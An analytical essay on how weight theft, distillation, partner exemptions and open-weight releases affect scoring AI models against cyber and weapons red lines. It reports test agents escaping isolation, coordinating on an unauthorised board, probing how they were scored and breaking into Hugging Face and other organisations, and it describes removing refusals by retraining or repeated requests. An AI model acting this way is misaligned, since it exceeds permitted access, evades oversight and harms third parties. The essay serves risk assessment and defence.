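Anthropic introduced a stricter security standard, called ASL-3, with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The company described more than 100 controls, aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. For example, two people must approve access to the model's weights, and Anthropic limits how quickly data can leave the computers that store them.

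That limit works because a leading model's weights are so large. Suppose they fill two terabytes and an attacker can send out one megabyte a second without setting off an alarm. Copying them would take about 23 days, which would give the security team time to notice. Anthropic called its first version of this control preliminary.

The standard did not cover states that use new methods of attack. In the same month, Anthropic also narrowed its promise about insiders. According to the policy's change log (Anthropic, 2026), version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state, whereas the earlier text had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. ASL-3 is therefore close to RAND's level 3 but does not cover some of the insiders that level 3 should stop.

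The company has since added to its defences. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a company-wide programme that began in April 2026, when Anthropic decided that its exposure was growing faster than its defences and that Mythos had become a target for well-resourced attackers. It moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, cut the number of accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data, and set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default.

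These measures are sensible, but Anthropic did not say which attackers they would stop. In its assessment of Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that a determined state would have a significant chance of getting at the model's unsafeguarded biology capabilities. Nobody scoring Fable 5 should assume that its weights are safe from such a state.

For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI introduced stricter isolation, encrypted the checkpoints and began monitoring everything the model does internally, including its written reasoning. The model also had to pass an alignment test, which checks for unwanted behaviour, before staff could use it. Encryption makes a stolen checkpoint useless to anyone without the key. It protects a running model less, because the computer normally has to decrypt the weights to use them. RAND's level 4 therefore also calls for confidential computing where it is available, which uses special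 hardware to protect data during use. OpenAI's summary is too brief to place Astra on RAND's scale.

### Known leaks

RAND knew of two permanent leaks of models that were among the strongest of their day, one from Meta in 2023 and the other from the French company Mistral in 2024. It considered one of the two debatable. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI reported any theft of weights when they described their security in August and September 2026.

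Their silence is only mildly reassuring. According to RAND, most advanced intruders stay undetected for years. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the great majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. A company may not know that its weights have been stolen, or may know and have reasons not to disclose it.

Thieves can also steal the knowledge of how to build a model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that this knowledge is harder to contain than weights, because it is spread across code, documents and people's heads, and someone can pass on some of it in a short conversation. A rival would still need to train its own model, but that model would have only the safeguards the rival chose to add.

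### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on the answers of a stronger one, does not require access to the stronger model's weights. Companies routinely distil their own models into cheaper versions. Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling Claude without permission, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026).

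| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Abilities it was after |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading other models' answers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, tool use, multi-step tasks, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, tool use |

The total was more than 16 million exchanges, or roughly 670 per account, which might not look unusual for a single customer. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced those that Anthropic banned. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

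Anthropic competes with these developers and supports the export controls that restrict their access to chips, so it has an interest in how people see the episode. But it gave specific grounds for its accusations, such as account data that it traced to individual researchers at DeepSeek.

Weapons and cyberattacks were not among the listed targets. Distillation copies only the answers the product gives, so a classifier that blocks questions about pathogens also keeps answers to them out of the copy's training data. But no classifier blocks ordinary programming, which uses many of the same skills as hacking. Distillation is therefore a bigger problem for the cyberattack line than for the weapons line. Anthropic considers distilled models unlikely to keep Claude's safeguards. This is plausible, but Anthropic published no tests of the copies.

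The campaigns also weaken one argument for product safeguards. Account bans slow an attacker who has to start again with each new account, but they do little against one who can buy access to thousands. A lone novice probably can't do that, but a state or a large criminal group can.

### Staff, testers and partners

Some people can get a version with fewer safeguards without stealing it, because the company gives it to them. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had begun to exempt selected organisations from some classifiers. It checks that each organisation is legitimate, has basic security and has followed the rules in the past. It also monitors their use and can switch the classifiers back on.

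An outsider could misuse such an exemption by stealing a partner's API key, the code that lets the partner's software use the model. Anthropic pays specialist firms to look for leaked keys on black markets, especially keys from exempt organisations. A stolen key is much less serious than stolen weights because Anthropic can cancel it once somebody notices the theft.

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) considered both theft of Claude Opus 4's weights and abuse of these exemptions unlikely, but acknowledged that nobody could yet confidently quantify the risk of catastrophe from AI-assisted weapons. Mythos 5 is a far more valuable target than Opus 4 was.

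The experts RAND consulted disagreed about much of what states can do, but they generally agreed that insiders are a significant danger. Employees may also cause harm by mistake, and at the end of August 2026, Anthropic was still building controls to prevent its staff from accidentally running agents with weaker protections than the company intended.

### Break-ins during tests

The worst known accidents with unsafeguarded models happened while companies were measuring how dangerous the models were. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of agents when some left their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board and about 700 of those took part in the attack. They seemed mainly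 to be trying to find out how the test was scored.

METR's investigators, one of them from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and read the material partly with the help of AI agents, which were often unreliable. OpenAI did not pay for the work but provided free use of its models, and it could remove non-public information from the report. METR said that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions except what the report pointed out.

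Anthropic then searched its records of 141,006 test runs in which Claude might have reached the internet. In July it disclosed three incidents in which a model had broken into real organisations' systems, and in September it added a fourth, from January, that the first search had missed. The models were Mythos 5, Opus 4.7, an early version of Opus 4.6 and an internal research model. All four incidents happened in tests built by Irregular, which also tested Astra.

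In both companies' tests, isolation was supposed to contain the models, and most of the safeguards that protect a product were missing:

| Safeguard | OpenAI's agents | Anthropic's models |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers against cyber misuse | Off | Off |
| Live monitoring | Reasoning monitors not running on these tests | Rare; mostly checks of a sample afterwards |
| Isolation from the internet | In place, but the agents got around it | Intended, but a mistake left the internet open |
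| Would product safeguards have helped? | Yes, by OpenAI's later tests | Fable 5's classifiers would have blocked the three main incidents |

OpenAI had also reduced its models' tendency to refuse cyber tasks. In its first account of the break-in, OpenAI (2026) explained that it had deliberately left the deployment safeguards off to measure the models' full ability. A good capability test requires leaving them off. The two companies' mistake was to rely so heavily on isolation once the other protections were gone.

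These findings support using the product score to describe what customers can do. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the models' tendency to attack surrounding systems could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. The monitoring OpenAI had in place by August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Both results come from tests OpenAI ran after the incident, when it knew what to look for.

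A product score would have missed the model that did most of the damage in the same incident, because it was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to sell. OpenAI has since deactivated and encrypted the prototype. The agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters, so a company guarding its weights has to consider its own models as possible intruders.

Partners may run versions much like the ones in these accidents, because Mythos 5 runs without cyber safeguards for approved users as well as testers. When Anthropic recreated part of the incident in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. A partner who gives the model an ordinary task is much less likely to see this behaviour, because the simulation asked for a cyberattack and offered no legitimate solution. By the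 end of August, Anthropic had asked outside testers to isolate their environments, set explicit limits and monitor every run, but was still working on similar rules for Mythos 5 partners.

Any single run is unlikely to cause such an accident. The three incidents Anthropic disclosed in July involved six of the 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. But companies run these tests many thousands of times, so even a small chance per run can produce an accident.

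The Hugging Face break-in is stronger evidence about the cyberattack line than any test on a practice network, because the agents attacked a real company without a person directing them. Whether they crossed the line depends on the harm they caused. OpenAI reported that the agents obtained limited private data and gave no estimate of the financial loss. Hugging Face detected the attack and stopped it.

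### A security failure or a crossed line?

A defender of the product score can reply that regulators should punish poor security against theft under separate rules and continue to judge the product by what it offers customers. If thieves take explosives from a quarry, the owner has broken the rules on storage, but the quarry's permitted blasting was still safe.

This is a fair way to assign blame. It would be odd to decide after a theft that every earlier sale of Fable 5 had crossed the weapons line. Keeping the two scores separate also helps a company see what to fix, since better classifiers don't prevent theft.

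But a red line is supposed to prevent a catastrophe, and a security score that falls only after a theft comes too late, because nobody can get the weights back. Quarry regulators inspect the explosives store before they allow any explosives on the site, and they require a stronger store for a larger stock. A regulator could likewise require a certain RAND level before a company trains or keeps a model with a given ability. The requirement would have to depend on the model's score without safeguards, as OpenAI's security rule did in 2023.

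The reply also applies poorly to accidents. The companies were running the models without product safeguards when the models themselves broke into Hugging Face and the other organisations. Nobody had stolen the models. The Beijing red line on cyberattacks has no exemption for versions that customers never use.

### Putting theft into a risk estimate

The chance of theft can enter the calculation before anything has gone wrong. Let *S* be the expected damage a year that the safeguarded product adds, *U* the damage that the unmitigated model would add in attackers' hands, and *q* the chance that they have the weights. The expected damage is then

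*R* = (1 − *q*) × *S* + *q* × *U*.

In the exposure formula of Anterola and colleagues, theft would count as part of the leakage.

Take the invented figures from the earlier safety case, in which the product adds $2 billion a year and the unmitigated model $8 billion. Suppose that thieves have a 10% chance of success each year and that whoever succeeds shares the weights with every attacker. The risk grows over time, because a theft in the first year still matters in the third:

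| Year | Chance that the weights are out | Expected added damage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | $2.6 billion |
| 2 | 19% | $3.1 billion |
| 3 | 27% | $3.6 billion |

The estimate for later years may be too high, since a stolen model adds less once attackers can get equally good ones elsewhere.

The yearly chance depends on how many attackers try. RAND stresses that its estimates of success describe a single operation, and that the overall chance rises with the number of attempts. If each operation has a 2% chance, five independent operations a year give

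1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 10%,

and 20 give about 33%. As with jailbreaks, real attempts are not independent, so these figures are only a rough guide.

A single value of *q* also doesn't show who the thief is. A state that stole the weights would probably keep them, which would give amateurs nothing, while a criminal might sell them to anyone. An assessor should therefore estimate *S*, *U* and *q* separately for each group. For amateurs, who have almost no chance of stealing weights themselves, the result depends mostly on how well the classifiers work. For a capable state, it may depend mostly on the company's security, because a state with the weights doesn't need the product.

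## Open-weight models, where safeguards can be removed

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights for anyone to download, run and modify, whereas someone would have to steal the weights of Fable 5. Because users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards, its score without safeguards and its score as a deployed product soon become the same.

### Why the two scores converge

A downloaded copy runs without the developer's classifiers, monitoring and account bans, just as a stolen one does. The developer can keep these safeguards on its own hosted service, but users who dislike the restrictions can run the weights themselves. The developer also can't fix a jailbreak in downloaded copies or withdraw them.

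A downloaded model retains its refusal training, but further training can undo it. According to the UK AI Security Institute, basic techniques can remove refusals with few resources. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) reviewed attempts to make such safeguards harder to remove. They found that attackers could consistently undo the safeguards within several hundred steps of further training, far less than it takes to train a model. Removing refusals need not make the model less capable. When OpenAI rewarded its open-weight model gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests, refusals fell to nearly 0% and its scores on general science questions held up.

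Some open models barely need their safeguards removed. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a cyber task in AISI's tests, but the testers got past the refusals by repeating the request a few times. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the cyberattack or dual-use biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

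Testing only the released version of an open-weight model can give a very misleading score. The version of gpt-oss that OpenAI released scored zero on written questions about the stages of a biological attack because it refused to answer. After retraining, the model beat the human experts' score of about 20%.

The score without safeguards can also be too low. Someone with the weights can train the model to be better at a dangerous task as well as more willing to do it, so a tester has to estimate how capable attackers could make the model.

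### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI made such an estimate before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company retrained the larger version, gpt-oss-120b, to be as dangerous as possible. The researchers imagined an attacker who had technical skill, specialist data and millions of dollars' worth of computing, but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

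After removing the refusals, OpenAI trained one version for biology and another for cyberattacks. It trained the biology version to use a web browser and answer specialist questions, including some about laboratory protocols into which another model had inserted errors. It trained the cyber version on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, which involve breaking into a small system to find a hidden piece of text.

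OpenAI then compared the results with its closed model o3, which it had rated below High in both fields. For biology, it also compared them with the open models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

| Tests | Retrained gpt-oss against o3 | Retrained gpt-oss against open models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's biology tests | One point better on one test, worse on the others | Generally the strongest, often by a small margin |
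| SecureBio's biology tests | About equal on average | About 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 with browsing |
| Cyber tests | No better on any test | Not compared |

Cyber training helped very little. The model mostly failed for general reasons, such as managing its time badly or abandoning a promising approach, and on simulated networks every model scored 0% unless it received hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve 75% of them. An attacker could make that many attempts on a private copy of the software, but doing so on a live system would probably attract attention.

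OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) sets out the two questions behind the release: whether attackers could retrain the model to reach High capability, and whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. On the first, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that attackers could not, even with the company's own training methods. On the second, another open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss on most tests.

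This was the right kind of test for an open release because it measured the modified weights. However, OpenAI retrained only its own model, so it probably underestimated the worst that the other open models could do. That makes gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison, so it doesn't weaken the case for release.

The answer to the first question is less certain. OpenAI's training sets were small and its tools simple, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might gain more by restoring the dangerous material OpenAI had filtered out. The margin in biology was narrow. The retrained model came close to o3, and in July 2025 OpenAI had begun treating a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as High. The test covered the methods of August 2025, but people can keep retraining gpt-oss with better ones as long as copies exist.

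### Filtering the training data

An attacker can't recover an ability that a model never learned. O'Brien and colleagues, from AISI, the University of Oxford and the research group EleutherAI, tested this by training several models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without text related to biological threats.

The filter worked in two stages. A program searched every document for words from a blocklist, and if it found two or more, a small classifier checked whether the document contained dangerous material. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document the blocklist caught, about 8% of the main collection.

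The filtered models knew much less about dangerous biology, doing no better than guessing in one question format, and were no worse on unrelated subjects. O'Brien and colleagues then trained them on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out, in 10,000 steps, and the models resisted relearning it. Earlier safeguards had withstood less than a tenth as much retraining. Another safeguard, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous topics. Training on harmless encyclopedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but had no such effect on the filtered models.

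Filtering failed when the attacker supplied a scientific abstract containing the answer along with the question. Circuit breaking helped with this, but no defense O'Brien and colleagues tried withstood an attack that combined retraining with supplied text. They point out that someone who can find the right text can read it without a model. This is reassuring about single facts, but less so about a long project in which the model would have to find and combine dozens of papers.

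An attempt to go further by teaching the models false biology backfired, often raising their scores. The experiment also measured what the models knew, not what they could help someone do, and it used models with 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in the weights. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 has nearly 3 trillion, roughly 400 times as many. In late 2025, AISI thought it was still unclear how precise and effective filtering would be in practice.

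Two later tests on commercial models were less encouraging. OpenAI had cut several biology datasets by about half for gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability without those cuts. Halving the data is a much weaker measure than removing it, since a model can learn a fact from the copies that remain.

Moonshot tried filtering against cyberattacks in October 2026. It removed hacking material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. On the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the cuts made only a modest difference:

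| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |

The released model still solved more than twice as many tasks as its predecessor. K3.1 Pro is K3 with much more training, so if Moonshot filtered only the later training data, the model would have kept anything K3 had already learned about hacking. But the main reason is probably that hacking overlaps with ordinary programming, which Moonshot wanted the model to be good at. Weapons knowledge overlaps less with what customers need, so filtering is more promising there.

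### The catch-up argument

Open models also matter when judging closed ones. In late 2025, AISI estimated that open models trailed closed ones in general ability by four to eight months. The four-month figure is how long it took an open model to match a closed model's score on a broad index of tests by the firm Artificial Analysis. The eight-month figure is an upper bound, based on METR's measure of the length of task a model can complete.

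If that gap persists, an open model without lasting safeguards will pass a capability threshold within a year of a closed model passing it. The closed model's score without safeguards then shows which capabilities everybody will soon have. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) took this view in June, after the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) had called on organisations to prepare. Uren interpreted the call as a sign that the agencies no longer believed anyone could keep powerful hacking abilities from malicious actors, and he agreed.

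The forecast that open-weight models will catch up is a weak reason to blame the closed developer. Unless Moonshot learned from Claude's answers, Anthropic did not cause K3.1 Pro, and keeping Fable 5 off the market would not have stopped Moonshot from releasing it. The forecast better supports using the score without safeguards as a warning than using it to judge one company's product.

### The gap in cyberattacks

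The forecast has held up well for cyberattacks. In July 2026, AISI estimated that open models were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used Epoch AI's index of cyber tests and got a similar figure for the next GLM model. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) updated the comparison in December, using three new practice networks with stronger security than the earlier ones.

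| Open model | Test | Closed model it matched | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI, short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, practice networks | Claude Opus 4.5 | Almost 7 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI's index | The best closed models of the time | 6 to 7 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | AISI, new practice networks | Claude Mythos 5 | 4 to 5 months |

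An open model can reach a headline result early while remaining well behind in reliability and skill, so no single figure shows how far it trails. Kimi K3 completed "The Last Ones", UK AISI's 32-step attack, in one of ten attempts in July, about three months after Mythos Preview first did so. However, its average of 17 steps was close to that of Opus 4.6, which was then five months old. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) adds that K3 never achieved the most serious kind of exploit on any of the 41 flaws in ExploitBench, while the strongest American models did so on about 20.

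The best closed models have also improved. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke into a hardened network with no deliberately planted route in, so they had to find their own. Neither Mythos 5 nor K3.1 Pro has completed AISI's hardest range. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, so if open models lag by four to seven months, one with the same ability would appear between January and April 2027. AISI warned in July that the fact that open models had caught up before did not show whether they would repeat the spring's large jumps, but K3.1 Pro has since done so.

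If Mythos Preview had probably crossed the Beijing cyberattack line in April, at least against weak targets, then K3.1 Pro has probably crossed it too. This holds under any of the scoring rules, because the model without safeguards has the ability, users can remove any safeguards the product has, and the release condition is the most permissive there is.

### The gap in biology

There is much less evidence on biology than on cyberattacks. AISI's comparisons cover only cyberattacks, and AISI warned in July against using them to draw conclusions about other abilities. SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on both biology and cyber tasks. But that is one evaluation of one model, and such biology tasks measure knowledge and planning more than success in a laboratory.

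The current capabilities of open models give some reason for concern. In an AISI study from 2025 or earlier, people without a scientific background wrote protocols for recovering a virus. Those with access to leading AI models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible one, compared with those who had only the internet. Open models have probably caught up with the models in that study, though writing a feasible protocol is still much easier than recovering a virus.

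If the general gap of four to eight months also applied to weapons, an open model with the abilities Anthropic attributes to Mythos 5 would appear between October 2026 and February 2027. No published test shows that such a model has appeared. The gap could be wider in biology if developers filter their training data. SaferAI's results suggest that Z.ai did not filter enough of the data for GLM-5.2, for which it published no safety framework.

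### Does the delay help defenders?

AISI calls the period between a closed model's arrival and the spread of its abilities an "adaptation buffer". During those months, defenders can use the closed model to find and fix flaws while its safeguards keep most attackers from using it. On this view, classifiers on Fable 5 are worthwhile even if they only delay the danger.

In the invented figures from the earlier safety case, a model adds $8 billion of expected damage a year without safeguards and $2 billion with them. Safeguards that work for six months before someone removes them would therefore avoid $3 billion of expected damage, and more if defenders use the time to make later attacks harder.

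The release of GLM-5.3's weights in late summer 2026 was an early test. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, thought the model matched Mythos Preview's hacking ability. More than a month later, he saw little public evidence of new harm and wrote that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos itself had become public in April. "Black October" followed, a rush of disclosures of critical flaws in widely used software. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his view but was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word. He expected an expensive and turbulent change in how the industry maintains software.

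These events support both sides. A disclosed flaw is one that somebody has found and can fix, so part of the rush may have been defenders doing their job. But emergency teams were under strain, and reported break-ins had also increased. Lambert did not establish how many of the attacks involved open models. Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could steal files from the computer of anyone who visited it in Firefox, although a real attacker would still have needed to get people to visit it. Black October is good evidence that defenders had not finished preparing when GLM-5.3 appeared, but we can infer little from it about who caused the harm.

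Open models help defenders too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself against OpenAI's agents in July. Open models are also cheap. A full attempt at AISI's 32-step attack cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, but an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. However, attackers pay the same low prices and can often act faster. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos told reporters that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

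A delay of a few months therefore helps a software company that can send out a fix overnight much more than it helps a hospital with old equipment. It would help even less against biological weapons, because developing a vaccine and building the capacity to distribute it usually take much longer. The delay is a good reason to give Fable 5's cyber safeguards some credit, if the credit shrinks as open models catch up.

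### The moving baseline

The Beijing red line on weapons forbids systems that "substantially increase" what people can do, but it does not specify a baseline. If the baseline is all the tools already available, each open release raises it and lowers the next model's score.

Suppose an increase counts as substantial if it doubles an attacker's chance of success compared with the best tool already available. The chance starts at 1%, and each new open model raises it by 30%. It reaches 2.2% after three releases and almost 14% after ten, but no model crosses the line, because each one is compared with the model before it.

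OpenAI's second question about gpt-oss, whether the release would significantly advance open models, used a baseline of this kind. Wallace and colleagues warned that a series of open releases could push abilities to High or Critical levels without any clear jump, and urged developers to consider absolute risk too. OpenAI considered absolute risk in its first question, by testing gpt-oss against the High level.

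The baseline also affects closed products, because Anthropic's proposed severity scale compares every jailbreak with the tools already available. A jailbreak that unlocked Mythos 5's full hacking ability would have scored high on capability gain in June, but by December a reviewer could point to K3.1 Pro and score the same jailbreak much lower.

There is a good argument for comparing a new model with last month's models when deciding whether to release it. If criminals can already download K3.1 Pro, blocking an equally capable product does little to stop them and takes a tool away from defenders. But a red line is also supposed to record when the world has reached a level of danger that people meant to avoid, and this comparison can't do that.

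A fixed baseline solves this problem. Google DeepMind's cyber threshold uses one, a world without generative AI, while Anterola and colleagues found that neither of OpenAI's cyber levels specifies a comparison. But once one model has crossed a fixed line, every later model of similar strength crosses it too, so the line no longer helps anyone choose between them. A developer could report both the increase over the tools available at a fixed date, to decide whether a model has crossed the line, and the increase over current tools, to estimate how much a particular release would add.

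The Beijing cyberattack red line doesn't have this problem, because it forbids an ability regardless of what other tools can do. K3.1 Pro's ability to attack a network therefore counts in full.
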